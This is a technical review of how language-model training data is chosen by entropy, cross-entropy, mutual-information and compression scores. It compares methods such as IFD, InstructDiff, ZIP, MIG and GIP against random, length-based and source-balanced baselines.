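# Choosing training data for language models by entropy and mutual information: how the results compare with random and simple baselines

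## What is being selected, and what is it compared with?

A language model is first pretrained on a vast body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behaves after this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with calendar entries and scraps of web pages. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, and the choice of examples comes up in two places.

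*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the pretrained model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the response tokens. *Preference tuning* uses judgments from a person or another model about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers can use these judgments to train a reward model, which assigns any response a numerical score, and then tune the language model to raise that score. They can instead update the language model directly on the pairs, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). According to Lambert, instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, while preference tuning mostly affects style and preferences that are hard to write down.

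Selection starts with a *pool*, the full set of candidate examples, and a *budget*, the number of examples selected for training or, in preference tuning, the number of comparisons sent for labelling. Pool sizes vary widely. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford dataset still used for quick tests, has 52,000 examples, while the instruction mix for Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 939,000. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers studying selection typically pick about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000, whereas developers of deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions. The ratio of budget to pool also matters. Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least 5,000, which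 makes it hard for any selection rule to do much better than another.

The usual reasons for not training on all the available data are cost and noise. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as cheaper training and better instruction following, on the premise that data quality matters more than quantity. The cost argument is weaker for small pools. A full training run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama on all of Alpaca takes two hours and about $16 of rented hardware, according to *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024). Noise seems the better argument, at least for data generated or scraped in bulk, though Lambert notes that later training stages can make up for some of it.

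In preference tuning, labels are scarce. Lambert's example of a "smaller" contract for human preference data costs roughly $500,000, with delivery over six weeks. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing comparisons, justifies selection on the grounds that human annotation typically costs far more than the extra computing. Yet its experiments use a reward model instead of annotators to save money, and labels from models are cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels for TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. Those prices do not carry over to preference data, because short comments are quicker to label than pairs of long answers. But when a model supplies the labels, there is much less reason to ration them.

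In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularised the idea that a small subset might be enough. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples, most of them from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 200 of which they wrote themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and found them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The 1,000 examples were chosen by people and hand-written filters, without any information score, and the main comparison did not include a random 1,000 from the same sources. The closest thing to a control was a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. Tuning it on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher, on a six-point scale graded by ChatGPT, than tuning it on 2,000 unfiltered ones.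 The filters were simple rules, such as a minimum vote count and a minimum length of 1,200 characters. *LIMA* left open whether an automatic score could replace human curation, and many later papers have tried to show that it can.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

The methods that concern us replace the curator with a quantity from information theory.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution:

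H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2 and in nats when it is the natural logarithm. If a model spreads its next-token probability evenly over four words, the entropy is 2 bits. If it puts 97% on one word and 1% on each of the other three, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The calculation does not depend on which word is correct.

*Cross-entropy* involves two distributions, q for the data and p for the model:

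H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

In a written example, q gives probability 1 to the token that actually comes next, so the sum reduces to −log p of that token. The cross-entropy of an example is the average of this over its tokens. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token response, the values of −log p are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and their average is 2 bits. The *perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy, here 2² = 4. A model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

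A model can have low entropy and high cross-entropy on the same text if it assigns high probability to one continuation and the text continues differently. High cross-entropy is therefore an ambiguous signal for selection, because the example may contain something worth learning, or a typo or wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a related problem when training LIMA. Perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training while the quality of the model's responses improved, so they chose among saved versions of the model by hand.

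*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose that in preference tuning, a pair of responses, A and B, has not yet been labeled, and two reward models are equally plausible. One gives A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, so the entropy of the label is 1 bit. If we knew which reward model was right, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label would remain. The mutual information between the label and the choice of reward model is therefore 0.53 bits, which is how much we would learn from the label, on average, about which reward model is right. If both reward models instead gave 50% for another pair, the entropy of its label would also be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero, because either result would leave the two models equally plausible. The two pairs therefore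 tie when ranked by entropy, but the first ranks well above the second when ranked by mutual information.

### The experiment behind the evidence

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with the same design. Researchers score the examples in the pool, keep the top ones up to the budget, train a model on them and test it. They then train and test the same model in the same way on a *random baseline*, an equal number of examples drawn uniformly from the pool.

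*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares training on subsets chosen by scoring methods with training on five random subsets and on the full pool. It used two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million instruction examples from 16 sources, and a set of about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each subset, scored or random, contained 10,000 examples. One of the scores was the cross-entropy of an example, which the results tables label "Entropy". The base models were Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, and every run used three passes over the selected data. When Qwen2 was trained on the five random subsets of OpenHermes, its average scores ranged from 57.04 to 59.26, a difference of more than two points due to chance alone.

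The comparison is fair only if everything except the selected subset stays the same. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) states the rule that every method gets the same training configuration, budget and evaluation.

Preference tuning experiments differ slightly because the data is selected before it is labelled. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the model being trained write several responses to each prompt, then form candidate pairs from them. In one arm, they select pairs at random. In the other, they first select the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs whose two responses differ most in estimated reward. A judge model labels the selected pairs, DPO updates the model being trained, and the cycle repeats. Both arms use the same prompt pool, starting model and labelling budget.

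Their models have at most 7 billion parameters. Almost everything known about these methods comes from open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, though LIMA has 65 billion.

The tests come in two kinds. An *automatically scored benchmark* marks responses against fixed answers or rules. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions of fact, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions with verifiable requirements. A *judge-based benchmark* uses another language model to rate or compare responses. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and reports a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's response to another's. In MT-Bench, the judge grades responses. Judge models have biases, including one towards long answers, so it matters which kind of test was used to measure a claimed gain.

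### Why the full dataset is the wrong yardstick

Many papers instead lead with a comparison against a model trained on the whole pool. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 33% of a preference dataset matches or beats training on all of it on three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models tuned on a selected 10% of the data beat full-data models on nearly every test, and interprets this as a sign of "substantial redundancy and noise" in the original set.

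These results are real, but on their own they are not evidence that the score helps, because a random subset often beats the full pool too. Diddee and Ippolito base their study on this point. Studies usually use AlpacaEval to compare a model trained on the selected subset with one trained on the full dataset. Diddee and Ippolito compare it with models trained on random subsets instead.

*MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes its own selection method, reports results for a random 50,000 examples and for the full 939,000-example Tülu 3 mix they were drawn from. With Qwen2.5 7B, the random sample averages 41.11 on the judge-based benchmarks and the full mix 39.16. A selection method that scored 41 could therefore report a gain of nearly two points over the full dataset, with about a twentieth of the data, and still be no better than random selection. Llama 3.1 8B shows a smaller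 gap in the same direction, 39.36 against 38.40.

In this case, "less is more" holds for only one kind of benchmark. On the automatically scored benchmarks, Llama scores 68.79 when trained on the full pool and 64.25 when trained on the random subset. The random subset loses most on mathematics and code, with the GSM8K score falling from 83.40 to 70.36.

When training on a random subset works better than training on the full pool, the removal of bad examples cannot be the reason, because the subset contains, on average, the same proportion of them. Diddee and Ippolito suspect that part of the effect comes from training settings that nobody had tuned for the full dataset.

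Randomly selected data can outperform even a mix that experts put together. Ivison and colleagues drew random sets of 939,000 examples from the larger, unfiltered collection behind Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Two versions of this random baseline averaged 74.6 and 74.7 over seven tasks, compared with 73.3 for the official mix of the same size.

The full dataset is still a useful reference because it shows how much performance is lost with a small training budget. The loss is sometimes large. In the OpenHermes runs of Xia and colleagues, training on the full dataset beat all five random draws with both base models. But a comparison with the full dataset cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of training on less data.

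Diddee and Ippolito add a second control. They removed every example that any of the selection strategies had picked and drew random subsets from what remained. In most of their tests, these subsets did worse than all the others. The strategies do seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random draw also contains some of them, perhaps enough.

Beating a random draw still does not establish that the information measure is doing the work. Xia and colleagues found that selection by cross-entropy favours long responses, so a gain might come from length alone. Careful studies therefore include simple rules as further baselines:

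- *Longest responses.* Diddee and Ippolito keep the examples with the longest responses. *DeGMatch* (2026) ranks by the length of the whole training sequence instead, and separately tests the examples with the highest cross-entropy.
- *Clustering.* An algorithm such as k-means groups examples with similar content, and the selection then draws on every group. Xia and colleagues combine this with length, taking examples from each cluster by token count and in proportion to the cluster's size.
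- *Equal shares per source.* The *balanced random baseline* takes equal numbers from each source dataset. When a source runs out, Ivison and colleagues divide its remaining share among the others.

Taking equal shares from each source can change a subset a great deal, because large pools draw unevenly on their sources. Ivison and colleagues gathered 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. Most of these examples come from two collections, FLAN and Open Orca, so a plain random draw also comes mostly from those two.

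## How do the information scores for instruction data work?

Computing an information score requires a language model that assigns probabilities, a compression program, a set of topic labels, or *embeddings* (vectors that represent texts, with similar texts having vectors that point in similar directions), whereas a random draw requires only a list of the examples in the pool. Cross-entropy ranking, IFD and InstructDiff score each example separately. ZIP, MIG and Greedy Information Projection score an example by what it would add to the subset selected so far, so its score changes as the subset grows.

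### Scoring a response with one model

Cross-entropy ranking takes an example and a language model, and returns one number. Xia and colleagues give the formula as

C = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens. They keep the examples with the highest values, on the assumption that higher cross-entropy means better data.

As printed, the formula adds up the token values instead of averaging them, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has 20 tokens at 3 bits each, and another has 400 tokens at half a bit each. The totals are 60 and 200 bits, so the long, predictable response ranks first, although it would rank last by the average. Xia and colleagues' selection did favour long responses, often paired with simple instructions. In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar rule that selects the examples with the highest training loss, which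 is normally an average over tokens. Their selection for Mistral 7B averaged 981 tokens per example, compared with 976 for a random draw. The two studies used different data pools, but the length bias in Xia and colleagues' selection probably comes from the summing.

### What the instruction contributes

A response can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to its instruction, for example because it contains unusual names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, try to remove this effect by computing the cross-entropy of the response twice, with and without the instruction in front of it:

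s(A|Q) = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

s(A) = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

IFD = s(A|Q) / s(A)

Q is the instruction, A is the response, and N is the number of tokens in the response. An IFD of 0.6 means that 60% of the response's cross-entropy remains when the model is given the instruction.

In this original version, Li and colleagues first sort the instructions into 100 clusters, take 10 examples from each, and train the scoring model on these 1,000 examples for one pass. They then use it to score the whole pool. They discard examples with an IFD above 1, where the instruction makes the response less likely, because the instruction and response probably do not belong together. From the rest, they select the examples with the highest scores, which they interpret as the most difficult instructions.

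IFD has a close link to mutual information. For one particular instruction and response, the *pointwise mutual information* is log [p(A|Q) / p(A)], the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of the response. Its average over all pairs is the mutual information between instructions and responses. Since log p(A|Q) equals −N s(A|Q), and log p(A) equals −N s(A), the pointwise mutual information per token is

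s(A) − s(A|Q)

and dividing by s(A) gives

IFD = 1 − [s(A) − s(A|Q)] / s(A)

Suppose a response has s(A) = 2.0. If the instruction lowers the cross-entropy to 1.2, the pointwise mutual information is 0.8 per token and the IFD is 0.6. If the instruction lowers it only to 1.8, the pointwise mutual information is 0.2 per token and the IFD is 0.9. Selecting for the highest IFD therefore favours pairs like the second, where the instruction gives the scoring model less information about the response. A method that aimed to maximise the mutual information between instructions and responses would do roughly the opposite.

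A reasonable argument for this choice is that the model has less left to learn from a pair if the instruction already helps it a great deal. But IFD can also be high because the instruction allows many different responses, as "write a story" does, or because the response is so generic that it would fit almost any instruction. Neither is an obvious reason to train on the pair, and the cut-off at 1 does not remove either kind of pair.

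Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) illustrate this objection in *T-SHIRT* with a hypothetical response in which the instruction raises every token's log-probability by just 0.01. No token depends much on the instruction, but the score is about 0.99, close to the highest that selection allows. When GPT-2 scores Alpaca-GPT4 (Alpaca with responses by GPT-4), the instruction changes the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01. For example, a model can predict "Einstein" after "Albert" in a response about a famous scientist without seeing the instruction. The researchers also found that replacing "average" with "mean" in one arithmetic instruction made the score drop sharply. To address these problems, they count only the tokens that the instruction affects most, score each example several times with small random changes to the embeddings, and prefer examples whose scores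 stay high and stable.

IFD tends to favour short instructions with long responses, and its link to mutual information helps explain why. By Bayes' rule, pointwise mutual information equals log [p(Q|A) / p(Q)], and since p(Q|A) is at most 1, it cannot exceed −log p(Q). So an instruction can reduce the response's total surprise by at most the instruction's own total surprise. Language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately here, but the point carries over. Suppose an instruction has a total surprise of 60 nats and s(A) is 2 nats per token. Over a 600-token response, the instruction can reduce surprise by at most 0.1 nats per token, so the IFD is at least 0.95. Over a 60-token response, it can reduce surprise by up to 1 nat per token, so the IFD could be as low as 0.5.

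The measured lengths fit this. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, though they attributed the short length to the unusually high perplexity of short texts. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, a GPT-2 version of IFD selected examples averaging 1,579 tokens, compared with 976 for random selection.

That version comes from *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which drops the practice run and scores examples with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2's IFD ranking of Alpaca has a rank correlation of 0.68 with Llama 2 7B's, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings match less closely at the top, where agreement matters most. Their top 5% have 28% of examples in common, compared with about 5% expected by chance, which makes GPT-2 a rough but real substitute for the larger model.

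The other change is to the formula. *Superfiltering* divides perplexities instead of cross-entropies, and so do T-SHIRT and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*. With natural logarithms, this ratio is

PPL(A|Q) / PPL(A) = exp(−[s(A) − s(A|Q)])

It depends only on the pointwise mutual information per token, without the division by s(A). The papers call both versions IFD, but they can disagree:

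| Pair | s(A) | s(A\|Q) | Ratio of cross-entropies | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The original formula ranks pair 1 higher and the later one ranks pair 2 higher, so the "IFD" baselines in different papers may not be the same method.

### How a short tuning run changes the model's uncertainty

Cross-entropy and IFD both depend on the probability of the tokens actually in the response. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, rank by entropy instead, which takes in the model's whole next-token distribution:

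H = −(1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) log p(v | Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the outer one over the N positions in the response. They measure H with two models and select in four steps:

1. Draw a random 10% of the pool and tune the base model on it. The result is the "calibration" model.
2. For each example, compute ΔNLL, the cross-entropy under the calibration model minus that under the base model, and the *differential entropy* ΔH = H(base) − H(calibration).
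3. Discard the tenth of the pool with the highest ΔNLL and the tenth with the lowest.
4. From what remains, take the examples with the lowest ΔH, up to the budget.

"Differential entropy" here means the entropy before tuning minus the entropy after (ΔH), whereas in mathematics it usually means the entropy of a continuous variable. An example ranks near the bottom if tuning reduces the entropy on its response from 2 bits to 0.24 (ΔH = 1.76), and near the top if tuning raises it from 0.24 to 2 (ΔH = −1.76).

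Step 3 is meant to remove examples that teach the model nothing and examples the model cannot interpret, but it also removes some good ones. In one rejected example, the instruction is to give an antonym of "early", and the response, "Late," is correct. Its ΔNLL is 4.14, which means the calibration model assigns the response a per-token probability about 60 times lower than the base model does. In an example that Su and colleagues keep, the instruction is to name five potential stakeholders in the design of a regional park. Its ΔNLL is 0.06 and its ΔH is 0.16.

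The paper describes its selection rule inconsistently. In places, the text gives the rule as choosing the smallest *absolute* change in entropy (ΔH), but the algorithm chooses the lowest *signed* value. Given examples with ΔH of −0.4, 0.02 and 0.5, the algorithm would choose −0.4, while the rule in the text would choose 0.02. This makes little difference for general instructions and medical questions, because almost every ΔH is positive. For mathematics, about half the values are negative, so the two rules would select quite different data.

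Su and colleagues call a rise in entropy "cognitive expansion" and a fall "cognitive compression". They argue that mathematical reasoning benefits from keeping several routes to a solution open, while ordinary instructions benefit from settling on a standard kind of answer. This is plausible, but ΔH alone cannot establish it, because entropy would also rise if the calibration model had simply become less confident.

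The selection also depends heavily on which model computes the scores. The mathematics examples selected using two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, overlapped by 62–64%. The overlap was 37–46% for two Llama models and only 15–20% for a Qwen and a Llama, compared with around 10% if each selection were a random tenth of the pool. However, Su and colleagues found almost no correlation between ΔH and length, so the score seems to avoid the main bias of the cross-entropy methods.

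### Scoring the subset as a whole

A method that scores each example separately gives two copies of an example the same score, so it may well select both. ZIP, MIG and Greedy Information Projection try to avoid this kind of redundancy.

**ZIP** needs only a compression program. Yin and colleagues measure a set of texts by its compression ratio:

R = size before compression / size after compression

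Shannon showed that the best possible lossless code has an expected length equal to the entropy of the source, so a low compression ratio suggests that a text contains little repetition. Suppose the subset so far is 1,000 bytes and compresses to 500, for a ratio of 2. A near-copy adds 1,000 bytes but only 50 compressed bytes, which raises the ratio to 2,000/550, or 3.6. An unrelated text of the same size might add 480 compressed bytes, for a ratio of 2.04, so ZIP selects it over the near-copy.

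Checking every possible subset is out of the question, so the search is greedy. Each round has three stages:

1. Take the 10,000 examples with the lowest stored scores. At the start, an example's score is its own compression ratio.
2. Add each of these, one at a time, to the subset so far and compute the ratio of the combined text. Store this as the example's new score, and keep the 200 lowest.
3. Build a batch of 100 from those 200, at each step adding the example that leaves the batch with the lowest ratio.

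The batch joins the subset and the next round begins. A budget of 10,000 examples takes 100 rounds. Some stored scores come from combined texts and others from single examples, so they are not strictly comparable. When Yin and colleagues raised the stage 1 setting from 10,000 to 20,000, the trained model got worse. They suspect that the scores ZIP had not updated were too favorable compared with the updated ones.

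Yin and colleagues argue that a model's performance depends on the compression ratio of its training data and the training loss, which is the "entropy law" of their paper's title. They start by assuming that performance depends on these two factors and on the data's consistency and average quality. They then treat quality as constant and infer consistency from the ratio and the loss. The law is loose because they do not specify the functions involved, so its support comes from the curves they fit to the results of a handful of selection methods. The assumption about quality holds in their pool, where ChatGPT's average ratings of the selected subsets all fall between 3.95 and 4.10 out of 5. It would be riskier in a pool with a lot of junk, since random characters compress very badly.

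They also offer an argument from mutual information. If each answer depends only on its own question, then for two question-answer pairs

I(q₁q₂; a₁a₂) ≤ I(q₁; a₁) + I(q₂; a₂)

with equality when the answers are independent. Yin and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent answers to similar questions reduce what the model learns. But the inequality is about any dependence between the answers, including two correct answers that repeat each other. It is a better argument against redundancy than against inconsistency, and ZIP does not compute it in any case.

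ZIP tends to select short examples. Its selection for Mistral 7B averaged 543 tokens, a little over half the average for a random draw, probably because short texts have less room for repetition. A compressor detects only repeated strings, so two paraphrases of the same instruction can count as new material. ZIP uses no language model, so it selects the same data whichever model will be trained on it.

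**MIG** deals with paraphrases by working with topic labels. Chen and colleagues use one model to tag each example and another to give it a quality score. For the Tülu 3 pool there are 4,531 labels, which form a graph with an edge between any two whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.9. An example adds its quality score to each of its labels, and some of that amount then spreads along the edges. The share that goes from label p to a neighbour q is

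a(p, q) = α w(p, q) / [1 + α Σₖ w(p, k)]

where w is the similarity, the sum runs over all the neighbours of p, and α is set to 1. A label with a single neighbour at similarity 0.9 keeps 1/1.9, or 53%, and passes on 47%. So an example about algebra also counts, to a large extent, as an example about a closely related label.

The "information" in a subset is the sum over all labels of x^0.8, where x is the total a label has received. The exponent is below 1, so each further unit on the same label adds less. Take one label with 10 units and another with 1, and ignore the spreading. Adding one unit to the first label gains

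11^0.8 − 10^0.8 = 6.81 − 6.31 = 0.50

and adding it to the second gains

2^0.8 − 1^0.8 = 1.74 − 1.00 = 0.74

MIG chooses the candidate for the scarcer label when two candidates have equal quality, but higher quality can outweigh scarcity. For example, a candidate of quality 5 for the crowded label gains 2.42, while one of quality 3 for the scarce label gains 2.03. To save time, the algorithm estimates these gains from the slope of the curve, 0.8x^(−0.2), which in the one-unit case gives 0.50 for the crowded label and 0.80 for the scarce one.

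Chen and colleagues prove that the measure is *submodular*, which means that an example never adds more to a larger subset than to a smaller one contained in it. By a known theorem, greedy selection with exact gains therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee applies to the score and does not directly cover the trained model's performance.

MIG's measure is a coverage function that rewards good examples spread over many topics. It is not Shannon information, because there is no probability distribution over the labels, and doubling every quality score would multiply the "information" by 1.74 even though the data had not changed. Coverage may be a sensible goal, but the result depends on the tagger and the quality scorer. Examples with many tags also have an advantage, because each adds its full quality score to every one of its tags.

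**Greedy Information Projection** (GIP) starts from a formula for mutual information. In *Aligning the Query Space*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use an embedding of length 1 and at least one score for each candidate example. In one version, GPT-4o rates each example for coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty, and the score is the sum of those ratings. The other version scores each example without a judge, by summing its similarities to everything in the pool.

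They then imagine a "query" vector q whose inner product with each candidate's embedding equals that candidate's score. The aim is to select examples whose embeddings can together reconstruct q. To connect this with information theory, they project a random Gaussian vector onto q and onto the selected embeddings. With one score per candidate, the mutual information between the two sets of projections is

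I = ½ log (|q|² / |r|²)

where r is the part of q that no combination of the selected embeddings can reproduce. If the subset accounts for three quarters of the squared length of q, then I = ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Several scores per candidate turn the lengths into volumes, and the algorithm then works with a simpler sum of squared lengths. The Gaussian vector is a mathematical device, so this is not the mutual information between any of the texts.

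In practice the algorithm just keeps a running score for each candidate. It takes the one with the largest squared score, then lowers every other score by

similarity to the chosen example × the chosen example's score

Suppose three candidates score 5, 4.8 and 3. The second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to it. GIP takes the first, and the scores of the other two fall to 4.8 − 4.5 = 0.3 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. It takes the third next, even though the second started with a much higher score.

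Squaring the running score means GIP can choose a worthless example because it resembles a good one. If the second candidate's score were 0 instead of 4.8, its running score would be −4.5. Squared, this is 20.25, more than the third candidate's 6.25, so GIP would choose the second candidate. The squaring makes sense geometrically, since subtracting a vector can help with the reconstruction, but a training example can't be subtracted. Similar examples usually have similar scores, so this problem may be rare. Dong and colleagues instead list as limitations that GIP relies on good embeddings and can neglect whatever the score undervalues.

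### How close are these scores to Shannon information?

The methods can be sorted from the most literal use of information theory to the least:

| Method | What it computes | Relation to Shannon's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ranking | Bits needed to encode the text with a language model | Direct |
| IFD | Pointwise mutual information, rescaled | Direct, though selection favours low values |
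| InstructDiff | Difference between two models' entropies | Real entropies, but the difference is not a mutual information |
| ZIP | Size of the text before and after compression | A rough estimate of redundancy |
| GIP | How well embeddings reconstruct a score vector | Real mutual information, but between artificial variables |
| MIG | Quality-weighted coverage of labels | The name only |

Applying the theory literally does not settle which examples to choose. A response made of random characters has very high cross-entropy and barely compresses, so cross-entropy ranking and ZIP would both tend to select it. Its IFD would be close to 1, because an instruction barely helps a model predict random characters, so chance would determine whether it survives the cut-off. MIG, which applies the theory least literally of the six, would probably not select it, because a competent quality scorer would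 give it a low score.

The methods treat exact duplicates differently. In GIP, a second copy has a running score of zero, and in ZIP it raises the compression ratio. MIG penalizes duplicates much less. If a label holds 1 unit, the first copy of an example with quality 1 gains 0.74 and the second gains 0.67.

The methods differ most in how they use entropy. Cross-entropy ranking selects text to which the model assigns low probability, whereas InstructDiff selects examples on which tuning reduces the model's uncertainty least, or even increases it. Su and colleagues also tried ranking by the base model's entropy alone, and found that whether low or high entropy works better depends on the subject. On mathematics, the lowest-entropy tenth of the pool gave an average score of 29.8, compared with 25.8 for random selection and 21.6 for the highest-entropy tenth. On medical questions the order reversed,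 with 37.7 for the lowest, 46.8 for random and 57.0 for the highest. The mathematics runs used Qwen2.5 7B and the medical runs Llama 3 8B, but the choice of model cannot fully explain the reversal, because with Llama the lowest-entropy examples also did better on general instructions. Choosing the wrong end of the ranking can therefore give much worse results than random selection. InstructDiff's rule of taking the lowest ΔH beat random selection on both subjects, which is the best argument for comparing two models instead of relying on one.

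## What gains over random subsets do the authors report?

Of the methods described so far, MIG has the most detailed comparison with random selection. Chen and colleagues used it to choose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 mix, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them for three passes. The resulting model has an overall average of 55.32. That is 3.5 points higher than the same base model trained on a random 50,000 examples (51.81) and 1.7 points higher than the one trained on the full pool (53.59), which is about twenty times larger. The overall average gives equal weight to six automatically scored benchmarks and three judge-based ones, and MIG scores higher than random selection on both kinds.

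The other two models tested on this pool show similar gains. Mistral 7B scores 51.73 with MIG and 48.51 with random selection, and Qwen2.5 7B scores 59.81 with MIG and 57.32 with random selection. These two results are a cleaner test than the Llama result because Chen and colleagues used Llama to tune MIG's settings for this pool.

They also trained Llama on subsets of two other pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has a million examples, and 50,000 chosen by MIG give a score of 48.21, compared with 44.34 for a random 50,000. The third pool, X-sota, combines 306,000 conversations from collections that already have a good reputation, and 6,000 examples chosen by MIG give 41.80, compared with 39.81 for a random 6,000. MIG beats random selection in all five comparisons, by 2.0 to 3.9 points, although each random score comes from a single draw. However, training on the full pool beats MIG by 1.0 point on OpenHermes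 and 0.4 on X-sota.

One benchmark can make a large difference to these averages. On OpenHermes, the random subset scores 51.23 on MMLU, while MIG scores 63.81. Each automatically scored benchmark counts for a twelfth of the overall average, so MMLU alone accounts for about 1 point of the 3.9-point lead. Random selection scores higher than MIG on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with 50.00 against 45.73.

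### Budget and number of passes

Selection might be expected to matter most when the budget is small, since a large subset has less room to differ from a random one. Chen and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3 with three budgets and two, three or four passes over the selected data:

| Budget | Random (2 / 3 / 4 passes) | MIG (2 / 3 / 4 passes) | Lead, each at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46.76 / 49.42 / 50.39 | 49.13 / 52.36 / 51.11 | 1.97 |
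| 20,000 | 48.23 / 50.36 / 51.08 | 51.18 / 53.71 / 53.14 | 2.63 |
| 50,000 | 49.78 / 51.81 / 50.68 | 52.88 / 55.32 / 55.14 | 3.51 |

MIG outperforms random selection in all nine comparisons, and its lead grows with the number of examples selected. Its best result with 10,000 examples is better than the best random result with 50,000. Training on 20,000 examples chosen by MIG matches training on the full pool.

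The lead over random subsets has to shrink as the budget approaches the whole pool, but the largest budget tested is about 5% of the pool, which is too small to show where that happens.

The gain also depends on the number of passes. Random subsets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples do best with four passes, while MIG does best with three. At 10,000 examples, MIG leads by 2.9 points if both get three passes and by 0.7 if both get four. Most studies of selection use the same number of passes for every method, which can favour whichever method suits that number.

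### How much of MIG's gain comes from its information objective?

MIG's quality scores come from DEITA, an earlier selection method that trains language models to predict ChatGPT's ratings of quality and complexity. MIG's subsets might therefore do well mainly because these scores favour good examples, rather than because of MIG's objective.

Two of the baselines help to separate these effects, because they use the same scorer. DEITA itself takes the highest-scoring examples and skips any that are too similar to those it has already chosen. QDIT combines DEITA's scores with a different measure of coverage, computed from the similarity between embeddings. Their leads over random selection are:

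| Pool and model | DEITA | QDIT | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.02 | +1.31 | +3.51 |
| Tülu 3, Mistral 7B | −0.82 | +0.33 | +3.22 |
| Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 7B | +0.79 | +1.18 | +2.49 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B | +2.74 | +3.46 | +3.87 |
| X-sota, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.34 | +1.00 | +1.99 |

On Tülu 3, the scorer and a simpler diversity rule account for at most about half of MIG's gain over random selection, so MIG's own objective seems to add something. On OpenHermes, however, QDIT achieves nine-tenths of MIG's gain without that objective. With Mistral, DEITA does worse than random selection mostly because of HumanEval, where it scores 11.59 and random selection scores 42.07. A gap that large suggests that the model stopped producing code in a usable form.

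Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the DEITA score in MIG with the number of topic labels, IFD, or a constant that treats every example as equally good. The DEITA score did best on both kinds of benchmark, so MIG's full gain depends on the quality score as well as the objective.

The other informative ablation turns off the spreading of credit between similar labels. With Llama on Tülu 3, this lowers the overall average from 55.32 to 52.56, which is only 0.75 above random selection and slightly below DEITA. Most of MIG's gain over random selection on this pool therefore depends on the label graph. A plausible reason is that, without spreading, two labels with nearly the same meaning count as separate topics, so MIG gives credit for the same content twice. The ablation may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the other settings were tuned with spreading on.

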